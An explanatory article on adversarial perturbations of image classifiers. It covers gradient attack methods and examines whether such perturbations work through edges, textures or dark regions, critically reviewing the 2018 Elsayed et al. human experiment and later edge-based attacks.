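# Adversarial image perturbations and human-visible structure: edges, textures and dark regions

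## What an adversarial perturbation is and what counts as visible structure

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that an algorithm computes to make a neural network give a wrong answer. To a person, the perturbed image usually looks unchanged or slightly noisy. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first pointed out the effect in deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and researchers have since developed many ways of producing it. A recurring question is whether these changes correspond to anything people can see and name, such as a broken edge, an altered texture or a pattern in a dark region, and whether those things cause the error.

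### From pixels to class scores

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers in total. Each number is between 0 (dark) and 255 (full intensity), and software often divides them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1.

The classifier passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative results with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write this as F(x) =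 softmax(Z(x)), where x is the image and Z(x) is the list of scores. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability. With only two classes, scores of 3 for "cat" and 2 for "dog" give cat a probability of 73%, as do scores of 10 and 9, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores.

To set the weights, a training program measures the network's error on labelled images with a loss function, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which is how fast the loss would change with a tiny change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker uses the same method but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. The gradient now has 150,528 entries, one per input value, and a positive entry means that raising that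 value raises the loss.

### Size limits and gradient attacks

Without some limit the attacker could simply replace the cat with a photograph of a dog. Most attacks therefore cap the size of the perturbation δ, and two measures of size are common:

L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|) ≤ ε

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) ≤ ε

The L-infinity limit caps the change to any single value but lets the attacker change all of them. This cap, ε, is usually given in levels on the 0 to 255 scale, so ε = 8 allows each value to move up or down by at most 8. The L2 limit caps the total size of the change instead, so it allows large changes to a few values. Moving all 150,528 values by 2 levels gives an L2 length of about 3.04 on the 0 to 1 scale, and turning three black pixels white gives almost the same length, 3. Most people would miss the small change across the whole image but could well notice the three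 white pixels. Carlini and Wagner say that no such distance perfectly measures how similar two images look to people.

For a small perturbation, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the change at that input. Under an L-infinity limit the attacker gets the largest sum by moving every value the full distance ε in the direction of its own gradient sign. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called this one-step attack the fast gradient sign method:

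x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, y the correct class and ∇ₓ J the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so a pixel value that barely affects the loss changes as much as one that affects it strongly. A one-step perturbation with ε = 8 therefore consists almost entirely of +8s and −8s, over the sky as much as over the animal. Under an L2 limit, the best single step is ε · g/‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient, which puts most of the change where the gradient is large. The attacker's choice of limit therefore partly determines what a perturbation looks like.

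The gradient itself changes as the image changes, so one large step can overshoot. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each:

x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)))

The step size α was one level, and their rule for the number of steps gives ten when ε = 8. After every step, the clipping function resets any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the range 0 to 255 to the nearest allowed value. With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 100 can vary between 92 and 108. One that starts at 3 can vary only between 0 and 11, so pixels near black can brighten more than they can darken. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat the same procedure as projected gradient descent (PGD), now the usual name, and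 start it from random points inside the limit.

Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, an attack towards any wrong class. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class t. The attacker puts t in place of y and flips the plus to a minus, which lowers the loss for t:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, t)))

The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks matters with ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes. Kurakin and colleagues note that an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. Szegedy and colleagues had taken the opposite approach to the targeted problem, fixing the wrong class and searching for the perturbation with the smallest L2 length that produced it. None of the gradient-sign methods guarantees an error on a given image.

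### Why a strong perturbation need not look like anything

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear score to explain how such small changes can have any effect. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 inputs and equals the cat score minus the dog score. For some photograph, the score is 1, which means 73% cat. The weights, some positive and some negative, have an average absolute size of 0.001. The attacker may change each input by 2/255, or two levels.

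If the attacker moves every input against the sign of its weight, all the contributions point the same way, and the score falls by

150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18

It ends at −0.18. Cat drops to 45% and the answer is now dog. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, the contributions mostly cancel. The expected shift is zero, and with weights of about equal size the typical shift is

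√150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.003

which leaves cat at 73%. The aligned perturbation is 388 times as strong as the random one, and 388 is just the square root of the number of inputs. For a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels the ratio would be only 28.

Yet the two perturbations can look alike. Each changes every value by two levels, and if the signs of the weights follow no visible pattern, both look like faint coloured noise. They differ in how well they match the weights, which nobody can see by looking at the image. Goodfellow and colleagues printed the best possible perturbation for a linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s and remarked that people would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s. Conversely, a faint drawing of a dog, at the same two levels, may hardly shift the score, because its effect depends on how closely it lines up with the weights.

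Real networks are not linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity along the gradient-sign direction than along random directions. The example therefore shows how tiny contributions add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks make mistakes.

### Transfer and robust networks

A perturbation transfers when it is computed on one network but also fools another network, or a person. An attacker who cannot see the second network's weights cannot compute its gradient and has to rely on transfer. Nobody has the weights of a human visual system, so any gradient-based attack on people has to rely on transfer too. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, offer one reason why transfer might succeed between networks. Ordinary training rewards the use of any pattern that helps predict the class,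 including non-robust features, which a small perturbation can reverse. Networks trained on similar data tend to pick up the same non-robust features.

A robust network is one that resists small perturbations, usually because of adversarial training. This changes ordinary training in one place. For each batch of labelled images, the program first attacks the network as it currently stands, typically with the repeated attack. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, keeping the original labels. The next batch needs fresh perturbations, because the weights have moved. Mądry and colleagues put the whole procedure into one expression, with θ for the weights and E for the average over the data:

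min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum corresponds to the attack and the outer minimum to the training. A ten-step attack adds ten gradient computations to every update of the weights. Tsipras and colleagues note that this training may also require more data, and argue that it can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Training against L-infinity perturbations of size 8 does not ensure robustness to larger ones or to rotation of the photograph. Because the attack only approximates the inner maximum, a low loss on the perturbations it finds is good evidence of robustness but not proof.

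### Names for what people see

Visible structure is a pattern in a perturbation or perturbed image that people can see and name. Short rows of grey pixels can illustrate the usual names for these patterns.

An edge is a place where brightness or colour changes sharply, often at an object's outline. The pixel row 40 40 40 200 200 200 has an edge between the third and fourth pixels, where brightness jumps by 160. The row 40 70 100 130 160 190 spans almost the same range, but most people would see a gradient and no edge. A perturbation can change the step between two neighbouring pixels by at most 2ε, by raising one and lowering the other. At ε = 8 that is 16 levels, which is a small change to a step of 160 but could erase a step of 10 or create a faint edge where there was none.

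Texture is the repeated local pattern of a surface, such as fur, and is largely independent of the object's outline. *Human Texture Vision as Multi-Order Spectral Analysis* defines it as a region of complex repetition of features whose individual positions do not matter. A row of pixels with the values 90 110 90 110 has the same texture as one with 110 90 110 90, although every pixel differs. *Textures vs Non-Textures* points out that people see gravel as a texture but do not see a single stone as one. Whether an object counts as a texture can therefore depend on how close the camera is. Edges and textures also overlap. Gravel is full of small edges, and a perturbation that speckles the boundary of a furry animal changes both its edge and its texture.

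Brightness here means the pixel value, or the average value over a region. Adding 30 to every pixel turns 40 60 40 60 into 70 90 70 90, which raises the average from 50 to 80 and leaves the differences alone. Contrast is about those differences, and it has several definitions. *Choosing the Optimal Spatial Domain Measure of Enhancement for Mammogram Images* gives two of them, where I stands for luminance, the physical intensity of the light:

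Weber contrast = (I of target − I of background) / I of background

Michelson contrast = (I max − I min) / (I max + I min)

Weber contrast suits a small spot on a uniform background, and Michelson contrast suits stripes. If we treat pixel values as luminance, a pixel of 14 on a background of 10 has a Weber contrast of 0.4, while a pixel of 204 on a background of 200 has 0.02. The same four-level difference has twenty times the Weber contrast in the dark region. These numbers are only a guide, because screens do not emit light in strict proportion to pixel values. Root-mean-square contrast is more convenient for whole photographs. *Photoreceptor-specific scene statistics reveal melanopic structure in natural environments* computes it as the standard deviation of the pixel intensities, which is 10 levels for four pixels with values 90, 110, 90 and 110.

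Spatial frequency is how finely a pattern varies across the image. The row 90 110 90 110 90 110 90 110 completes a cycle every two pixels, the highest frequency a pixel grid can hold. The row 90 90 90 90 110 110 110 110 completes one cycle in eight pixels. The two rows have the same average brightness and root-mean-square contrast. Whether a person can see either pattern depends on viewing distance, because the eye's sensitivity depends on cycles per degree of the visual field and drops for very fine detail.

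Random noise has all of these properties to some degree. Noise of ±8 creates steps of 16 levels between neighbouring pixels all over a flat grey wall, so the presence of small edges isn't enough to show that an attack has affected edges in particular. When Szegedy and colleagues printed a perturbation, they sensibly magnified it tenfold and centred it on mid-grey to make it visible, but readers of such a figure see a pattern that they may never notice in the perturbed photograph.

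### Three separate questions

A definition of an adversarial perturbation should leave open what the perturbation looks like (visible structure), what in it changes a network's answer (network effect), and what in it changes a person's answer (human effect). In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the clean image, assuming that a small perturbation does not change the true class. They avoid defining adversarial examples as imperceptible, or as images on which networks and people disagree, because either definition would rule out adversarial examples for humans. A more recent survey, *Beyond Vulnerabilities* by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), likewise lists an attack's success rate and its imperceptibility as separate measurements.

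The answers can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. An attacker perturbs a photograph of a cat towards the class "dog", with ε = 8. Under magnification, the perturbation shows a faint arc beside each ear, a bit like the outline of a drooping ear, surrounded by coloured speckle. A viewer asked about visible structure would point to the arcs.

An experimenter then splits the perturbation in two. With only the arcs added, the network still gives 95% cat. With only the speckle, it gives 90% dog, so the speckle causes the network's error. Next the experimenter flashes the images to 100 people, who must choose between cat and dog. 90 people choose cat for the clean photograph, 90 for the speckled one, and 82 for the one with arcs. If that drop holds up in a larger sample, the arcs cause the human effect. Someone who had only studied the magnified picture would have wrongly blamed the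 network's error on drooping ears, though that explanation would be roughly right for the people.

The two halves might change the network's answer only when combined. In that case, the experimenter would have to test them together before attributing the error to either one.

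## The 2018 experiment that pointed to edges, textures and dark regions

In a 2018 paper, Elsayed and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, tested whether adversarial perturbations computed on neural networks could also affect people. After looking at the images they had made, they suggested that the perturbations might work through edges, textures and dark regions. Their experiment is good evidence that the perturbations affected people who saw each image for about a fifteenth of a second, but much weaker evidence about which parts of the perturbations were responsible.

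### Ten networks and an artificial retina

A perturbation computed on one network, for one fixed view of an image, usually looks meaningless. Elsayed and colleagues knew of two exceptions. Athalye and Sutskever had perturbed a cat photograph so that a network classified it as a computer even after geometric changes to the image, and the perturbed cat had features that look computer-like to people. Brown and colleagues had designed a patch that makes networks classify images as a toaster from many viewpoints, and the patch looks a bit like a toaster. Perhaps a perturbation that has to work in many settings relies on patterns that people also use. But Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues cautioned in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, that such an image may simply be getting closer to a real example of the target class.

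The team therefore attacked ten ImageNet networks at once. All ten were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and they came from six designs in the Inception and ResNet families. ImageNet has many classes that most people could not name, such as the Chesapeake Bay retriever, so the team merged some of them into six familiar classes in three pairs: cat and dog (pets), spider and snake (hazard), and broccoli and cabbage (vegetables). A network's probability for "dog" is the sum of its probabilities for the separate breeds.

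To get a single score to attack, the team took the geometric mean of the ten probabilities:

P(dog | x) ∝ exp( [log P₁(dog | x) + … + log P₁₀(dog | x)] / 10 )

A geometric mean gives a lot of weight to a network that confidently classifies an image differently from the others. If two networks give "dog" 90% and a third gives it 0.1%, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean, rescaled so that "dog" and "not dog" add up to 100%, is only about 30%. The attack therefore can't easily reach a high combined score while one network still confidently classifies the image as "cat".

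The experiment used the repeated targeted attack, with steps of 2 levels and ε = 32. If the largest change in a finished perturbation was less than 32, the team scaled the whole perturbation up until that change was 32. They kept an image of a cat perturbed towards "dog" only if it fooled all ten networks. They also compressed the pixel values of the original photographs from 0–255 to 40–215, so that every pixel could change by 32 in either direction. Even the darkest regions therefore had pixel values of at least 40 before the attack started.

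A change of 32 levels is large for this field, and people could see it on the screen. The team wanted a perturbation big enough that it might transfer, but small enough that someone with unlimited time would still name the original object. If unhurried viewers had seen a dog instead, critics could have said the team had simply drawn one.

In front of each network they placed what they called a retinal layer. The human eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, and a network that uses fine detail in the corners of an image is using something a person staring at the middle cannot see. For each point in the image, the layer works out the angle θ between that point and the centre of gaze, and from it the finest detail r that the eye could resolve there:

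θ = arctan(distance from image centre / distance from viewer to screen)

r = min(aθ, b)

The constants a and b come from measurements of the macaque visual system. For a 15.24 cm image viewed from 61 cm, the middle of each side is about 7° from the centre and each corner about 10°. The layer converts r into a cutoff frequency, makes several blurred copies of the image, and blends them at each pixel to match the cutoff there. The team trained five of the ten networks with this layer and added it to the other five after training.

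These choices affect what the perturbations look like. The gradient passes back through the blur before reaching the pixels, so neighbouring pixels near the margin will tend to get the same sign and move together. Fine speckle there does little to help the attack. If the resulting perturbations contain coarse patterns that people can name, the retinal layer is probably part of the reason.

### A brief image and a mask

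The 38 participants sat in a dim room and looked at a cross in the middle of the screen for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. An image then appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, for 20 milliseconds each. The masks interrupt the processing of the image after it disappears. Participants had up to 2.2 or 2.5 seconds after the masks to press one of two buttons, for instance "cat" or "dog". Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials, and each session used only one pair of classes.

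Participants saw each image only briefly, for two reasons. First, people with plenty of time hardly ever confuse a cat with a dog, so a small influence on their perception would not show up in their accuracy. When rushed, they make mistakes even on clean photographs, so a small influence can change their error rate. Second, brief viewing limits the time for feedback in the brain, from later stages of processing to earlier ones. The networks in the experiment have no such feedback, so human vision should resemble them more closely when viewing is brief.

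A conference reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues wondered whether participants made some errors by accidentally pressing the wrong button, since the buttons were randomly reassigned to classes between sessions. The team put labels next to the buttons and started sessions with practice trials that gave feedback. Accidental presses should also be about equally common with every type of image, so they would make a difference between conditions harder to see but would not create one.

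### What each condition rules out

Participants saw four types of image, and the argument of the paper depends on the comparisons between them.

The *image* condition is the clean photograph, with its range squeezed to 40–215. It gives the error rate due to brief viewing alone.

The *adv* condition uses the same kind of photograph, perturbed towards the other class in the pair, such as a cat towards "dog" or a spider towards "snake". More errors here than on clean photographs would show that the perturbation harms people's accuracy, but any visible disruption might do the same. Random noise, for example, would make a briefly shown cat harder to recognise without making it look more like a dog.

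The *flip* condition deals with part of this problem. The team turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the upright photograph. The flipped version has the same pixel changes, with the same average size and mix of fine and coarse detail, but it no longer lines up with the image, so a change computed for the cat's ear lands near its feet. If *adv* causes more errors than *flip*, the amount of noise cannot explain the difference.

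However, the flipped control matches the perturbations but not the finished images. For example, a column of six pixels that crosses an edge might have the values 60 60 60 180 180 180. A perturbation that adds 32 to the first three and subtracts 32 from the rest gives 92 92 92 148 148 148, which shrinks the step at the edge from 120 levels to 56. The same perturbation turned upside down gives 28 28 28 212 212 212, a step of 184. The two perturbations have identical statistics, but the first makes the edge much harder to see and the second makes it easier. A person might therefore do worse on *adv* because the perturbation hides the cat, without seeing anything dog-like.

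The *false* condition tests for this directly. The participant sees an image of something that is neither a cat nor a dog, such as an aeroplane, perturbed towards one of those classes, and has to choose between them, so either answer is wrong. Because the team perturbed equal numbers of images in each direction, people should choose the targeted class half the time if the perturbation only makes the aeroplane harder to see. If they choose it more often, the perturbation has influenced which mistake they make. The team used a slightly larger perturbation here, ε = 40, and accepted images that fooled seven of the ten networks.

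Another reviewer objected that cats and dogs look alike in a brief flash, which might cause the bias. The similarity could well make the effect larger than it would be for cats and lorries, but it does not explain why the same type of photograph produces more errors with the perturbation one way up than the other, or why an aeroplane looks more like a dog when the perturbation pushes the networks towards "dog". Participants also could not rely much on simple colour cues, because the team had removed images with obvious ones, such as pictures with large green lawns, which nearly always showed dogs.

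The four conditions can show that the match between perturbation and photograph matters, and that the perturbation's direction matters. But none of them separates one part of a perturbation from another, so they cannot show whether an edge, a texture or something with no name caused the effect.

### Networks changed their answers far more than people did

The team first tested the images on two networks that had not been used to create them. On a ResNet, the *adv* images produced the targeted answer for 87% of the pets, 85% of the hazard images and 57% of the vegetables. On an adversarially trained Inception network, the figures were 89%, 87% and 74%, so adversarial training offered no protection here. The flipped control images produced the targeted answer at most 1.5% of the time.

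The 1.5% figure slightly understates the effect of the flipped perturbations, because it counts only errors towards the target class and they caused other errors as well. The ResNet's accuracy fell from 99%, 98% and 96% on clean images of the three pairs to 93%, 91% and 85% on images with flipped perturbations. A visible perturbation of this size reduces accuracy somewhat even when flipped, which is why the control is needed.

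In the *false* condition, human participants chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs, and the difference from chance was statistically significant in each case. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes, then cats and dogs, then vegetables. The perturbations therefore did more than degrade the images.

When the correct answer was available, accuracy was lower on *adv* images than on clean ones. It was also lower on *adv* than on *flip*, with p < 0.001 for pets and vegetables and a borderline p = 0.05 for the hazard pair. The supplement to the earlier version gives the number of participants whose own accuracy moved in this direction:

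| Class pair | Participants | Less accurate on *adv* than on *image* | Less accurate on *adv* than on *flip* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets (cat, dog) | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Hazard (spider, snake) | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Vegetables (broccoli, cabbage) | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The last column is the important one, but on its own it is only moderately convincing. If flipping made no difference, each participant would be about as likely to do worse on one type of image as on the other. The chance of 22 or more out of 35 participants doing worse on a given type would then be about 9%. It would be about 8% for 16 or more out of 24, and 1% for 23 or more out of 32. These counts ignore the size of each person's difference, so the team's averages over all trials are a more sensitive test. It is reassuring that in all three pairs most participants did worse on the perturbations that were so damaging to networks, but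 a substantial minority did not.

Response times are harder to interpret. In the *false* condition, people answered fastest for the hazard pair, then pets, then vegetables, which is also the order of the bias from strongest to weakest. Elsayed and colleagues reported a correlation of −1 between the two, but it rests on only three points, one for each class pair. Splitting the trials by speed gives better evidence. The bias was significant among quick answers but not among slow ones, and the team suggested that people were more confident when the perturbation had worked.

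In the other conditions the pattern seems to reverse. Average responses to *adv* images were slower than to clean or flipped ones in every pair, although only two of the comparisons were significant. The team's explanation is that a perturbed cat image still has many cat features, which compete with the dog features in the perturbation and slow people down. An aeroplane image has neither cat nor dog features, so nothing competes with the perturbation. This explanation is plausible, but the team proposed it after seeing the results.

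A few images had large effects. In slides for a September 2018 talk, Elsayed and colleagues showed a photograph of a dog. Two of seven people called it a cat when it was clean, compared with one of six when it had the flipped perturbation and seven of seven when it had the real one. Another slide showed a spider that four of six people called a snake after a brief look. The team also emailed that image to 13 people, who could look as long as they liked, and none of them called it a snake. The team picked these examples for display, and each had only a handful of viewers, so they don't show how common such effects are.

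### How much was due to covering things up?

Some of the same researchers reported the comparison of *adv* and *flip* again as Experiment 1 of *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). This was the original experiment rather than a replication, since they state that it first appeared in the 2018 paper and the participant numbers are the same: 38 in total, with 35, 24 and 32 for the three pairs. They add that the participants came from the researchers' own institute, but none had worked on projects with the team.

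Across the three class pairs combined, people's error rate in the 2018 experiment was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on *adv* than on *flip* (95% confidence interval, p < 0.001). The interval may be slightly too narrow, because the test appears to treat one person's results on different class pairs as if they came from different people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) puts the drop in human accuracy at roughly 10%. Both estimates are small compared with the effect on the two test networks, which the same perturbations steered to the target on 57% to 89% of images.

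Veerabadran and colleagues also listed three weaknesses of the comparison. First, participants had only two buttons, so someone who thinks the cat looks like a fox, or like nothing in particular, may still press "dog". The *false* condition partly addresses this. Second, ε = 32 is larger than researchers normally use against networks. Third, a large perturbation could hide the regions that distinguish the two classes, while the flipped version leaves them visible because it lands in the wrong places.

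To look into this, they ran a version of the cat and dog task without a time limit (Experiment SI-5), with 50 participants from an online platform. The error rate was 0.135 with the adversarial perturbation and 0.089 with the control. The difference of 4.6 percentage points, or about one extra mistake in every 22 images, was statistically significant.

Hurried vision therefore can't fully explain the effect. People still make more mistakes on *adv* images without a time limit, so the perturbation may be covering useful parts of the cat, such as the eyes or the muzzle, that looking longer wouldn't reveal. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that obscuring may account for some of the effect in Experiment 1. The result doesn't prove it, since a perturbation that made the cat look slightly more like a dog could also cause a few extra errors without a time limit. Subtracting one gap from the other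 wouldn't give the share due to obscuring either, because the follow-up used different people, on their own screens, and only one of the three class pairs.

It is also hard to reconcile with the 2018 slides' claim that the transfer to people mostly vanishes when they look for longer. The transfer does shrink for some images, like the spider, but 13 people looking at one spider are a poor guide to the average image. Other groups have reached different conclusions about viewing time with different perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that common attacks do fool people, and *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that perturbations from robust networks had much the same effect on people at any viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds. Later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues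 avoided the time limit and the large perturbations by having people compare two versions of an image.

Some vision scientists would not call the 2018 images adversarial examples for humans. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, would require that a tiny perturbation could make a person see any image as any chosen wrong class, as attackers can do with a network. Their example is a photograph of bananas that a standard ResNet calls a crocodile after a change of at most 1% of the pixel range, or about 2.5 levels. They conjecture that no such change would make a person see a crocodile. The perturbations in the 2018 experiment were more than twelve times as large, and participants had only two answers to choose from. Their point about definitions seems right, but a reliable human effect of a few percentage points is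 still worth explaining.

### The four patterns

Elsayed and colleagues offered the beginnings of an explanation in a single sentence. They named four patterns in their perturbed images, with one picture to illustrate each:

- disrupting the edges of objects, "especially by mid-frequency modulations perpendicular to the edge"
- enhancing edges, by increasing their contrast or by creating a boundary between two textures
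- modifying texture
- taking advantage of dark regions, where a small change can look larger

The phrase about modulations is the most specific and also the least clear. It probably refers to light and dark bars that cross an outline and break it into pieces. "Mid-frequency" would mean that the bars are wider than single pixels but narrower than the object, though the paper gives no numbers. If an animal at brightness 150 stands against a background at 100, a perturbation with ε = 32 can change the 50-level difference by as much as 64. The animal could become 14 levels darker than the background in some places along the outline and 114 levels brighter in others. An outline that kept switching this way would be hard to follow in 63 milliseconds.

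Enhancement does the opposite, strengthening a faint line until it looks like part of an object. If the attack adds stripes to one side of the line and leaves the other smooth, people will see a border even when both sides have the same average brightness. Changing a texture could mean giving a smooth cabbage leaf some of the bumpiness of broccoli.

Weber contrast explains the point about dark regions. Adding 32 levels gives a contrast of 0.8 at a pixel value of 40, the darkest the team allowed in the original photographs, but only 0.16 at 200. So the change can be easier to see in shadow than in bright sky, whether or not the networks are sensitive to shadows.

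All four are reasonable guesses, and the team presented them as guesses. They wrote that they "did not design controlled experiments" on how the images worked and had only informally observed some apparent patterns. They gave an even better reason for caution in the earlier version, which was that they had designed the images to fool human perception, so human perception is a questionable tool for working out how the images do it.

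There are further reasons not to rely on the list. Judging by the slides, the four illustrations are a cabbage perturbed towards broccoli, two spiders perturbed towards snake and a snake perturbed towards spider, so none comes from the pets pair. The team also did not count how often each pattern occurred in *adv* images or in flipped ones. The count for flipped images would matter a lot because a flipped perturbation also adds texture, falls on dark areas and crosses some outlines by accident. If flipped images contained nearly as much altered texture as *adv* images, altered texture alone could hardly explain why people did worse on *adv*. Precise disruption of an outline depends more on alignment, so it is a somewhat better candidate explanation, but this is an argument from plausibility, not a measurement.

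Even a pattern that occurred only in *adv* images might be a by-product rather than what made the perturbation work. The team tested only whole perturbations, on both people and networks, so we can't tell from their success rates which items on the list had an effect.

### What changed one cat into a dog

The supplement to the earlier version also has a figure on which parts of the attack made an image look like the target class to people. It uses a single photograph, of a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog, which was not among the images in the experiment. After the attack, the cat looks like a dog even after long study, although its long white whiskers and the original line between the top of its head and the wall remain.

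The team varied the perturbation size from 8 to 40 and judged that the cat looked more dog-like even at 8. When they removed the retinal layer, the image looked less like a dog. As they reduced the number of networks used in the attack from ten towards one, the dog gradually disappeared. The two test networks showed a similar pattern on a cat image. Both still classified it as "cat" when the attack used one network, one switched to "dog" with five, and both did with ten.

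This led the team to suspect that the retinal layer and the large group of networks were both important for transfer to people, and that ε could be smaller. But the only human responses to the figure were the researchers' own impressions, and they had chosen a cat image on which subtle changes would be easy to see. A more typical cat image might have looked like a cat in every version.

Later work supports one of these suspicions and counts against another. Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to compare images and detected effects from much smaller perturbations, down to ε = 2. They kept the retinal layer in most of their experiments but found it was not essential, and they detected no reliably strong increase in human bias from adding it. For the one cat image, the 2018 researchers had seen a difference when they removed the layer.

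## Disrupting and strengthening edges

Elsayed and colleagues listed edges first among the patterns they described in 2018. They thought that some perturbations broke up the outlines of objects and that others strengthened faint lines. Later experiments show that deliberately changing edges can change a network's output. But an ordinary attack can change any pixel, and there is little evidence that it relies on edges in particular.

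### How an edge filter responds

The Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges, uses two small grids of weights called kernels:

```
left to right       top to bottom
 −1   0   1          −1  −2  −1
 −2   0   2           0   0   0
 −1   0   1           1   2   1
```

To measure the edge at a pixel, a program centres each kernel on it, multiplies the nine pixel values underneath by the weights and adds up the results. One kernel gives Gx, the change from left to right, and the other gives Gy, the change from top to bottom. Together they give the strength of the edge:

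G = √(Gx² + Gy²)

Suppose every row of a grey image has the pixel values 100 100 100 140 140 140, which makes a vertical edge. At the third pixel of a row, the column to the left is all 100 and the column to the right is all 140, so Gx = (1 + 2 + 1) × 40 = 160. The rows above and below are identical, so Gy = 0 and G = 160. G is also 160 at the fourth pixel, and it is zero in the flat areas.

An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can weaken or strengthen this edge by up to 40%. Raising the dark side to 108 and lowering the bright side to 132 shrinks the step from 40 to 24 and the response from 160 to 96. Lowering the dark side to 92 and raising the bright side to 148 increases the step to 56 and the response to 224.

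Alternatively, the attacker can break up the edge with stripes that cross it, alternately raising two rows by 8 and lowering the next two by 8. Each row still has a step of 40, so Gx is still 160. But the rows above and below any pixel now differ by 16, which adds a response of 64 at right angles to Gx. G rises to about 172, and the direction of steepest change tilts about 22° one way and then the other along the edge. The flat areas on both sides now have a response of 64 too.

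If the stripes are only one pixel wide, however, the rows above and below each pixel are the same and Gy stays at zero. The Sobel filter can't detect these stripes, the finest a pixel grid can hold, so an image can change while its edge map stays the same.

Many experiments use the Canny detector, which thins the gradients to narrow lines and then applies two cutoffs. Kansana, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) set them at 100 and 200 in *Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise*. A response above 200 counts as an edge, one below 100 does not, and one in between counts only if it connects to a stronger edge. At ε = 8, a perturbation can create a Sobel response of at most about 72 in a completely flat area, so no new line appears there. A step of 100 levels has a response of 400, which the attacker can't reduce below 336. Only edges with responses near the cutoffs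 are at risk, like the 40-level step that drops from 160 to 96.

### Subtracting an image's own edges

Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, took a hint from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most to a network and can resemble edge maps. If edges resemble the gradient, an attacker might be able to use them in its place, without any access to the network. Their attack computes the Sobel strength at every pixel and subtracts a multiple μ of it from all three colour channels:

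x′ = Clip(x − μ · G(x))

The experiment used 5,000 photographs from ImageNet V2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, and tested VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3. An attack succeeded if it changed the network's prediction. Attacks succeeded on some images for all three networks, most often for VGG-13. Adding the edges worked nearly as well as subtracting them.

The success rates were low for such large changes. Warnecke and Rieck measured the size of a change by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is lower for larger changes:

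PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / root-mean-square change)

At 20 decibels, the root-mean-square change is 25.5 levels, about three times that of a one-step perturbation with ε = 8. Even so, the attack on VGG succeeded for only 27% of images.

The phrase "subtracting the edges" is also misleading because the attack darkens a narrow band along each edge without erasing the edge itself. In the example above, G is 160 on both sides of the boundary. With μ = 0.1, both pixels lose 16 levels and the row becomes 100 100 84 124 140 140. The original step is still 40, and there is now an extra step of 16 on either side of it. The photographs also get visibly darker along the edges as μ increases. The experiment therefore shows that drawing over edges can fool a network, but it doesn't test whether removing them can.

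To test whether any change of this size would have worked as well, Warnecke and Rieck subtracted random noise from the same photographs, adjusting its strength until the PSNR matched that of the edge attack. They used only positive noise values because the edge attack only subtracts. The noise fooled VGG more often than the edge attack did, ResNet about equally often and Inception slightly less often.

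An attacker with a fixed total of squared changes therefore gains little or nothing by putting them on edges. Edge pixels may still be important, because the noise changes every pixel while the edge attack mainly changes a small fraction of them, as Warnecke and Rieck caution. On ResNet, the edge attack still did as much damage as the noise. If edges covered a tenth of a photograph, a PSNR of 20 would mean changes of about 81 levels on the edges and none elsewhere, compared with 25.5 levels everywhere for the noise.

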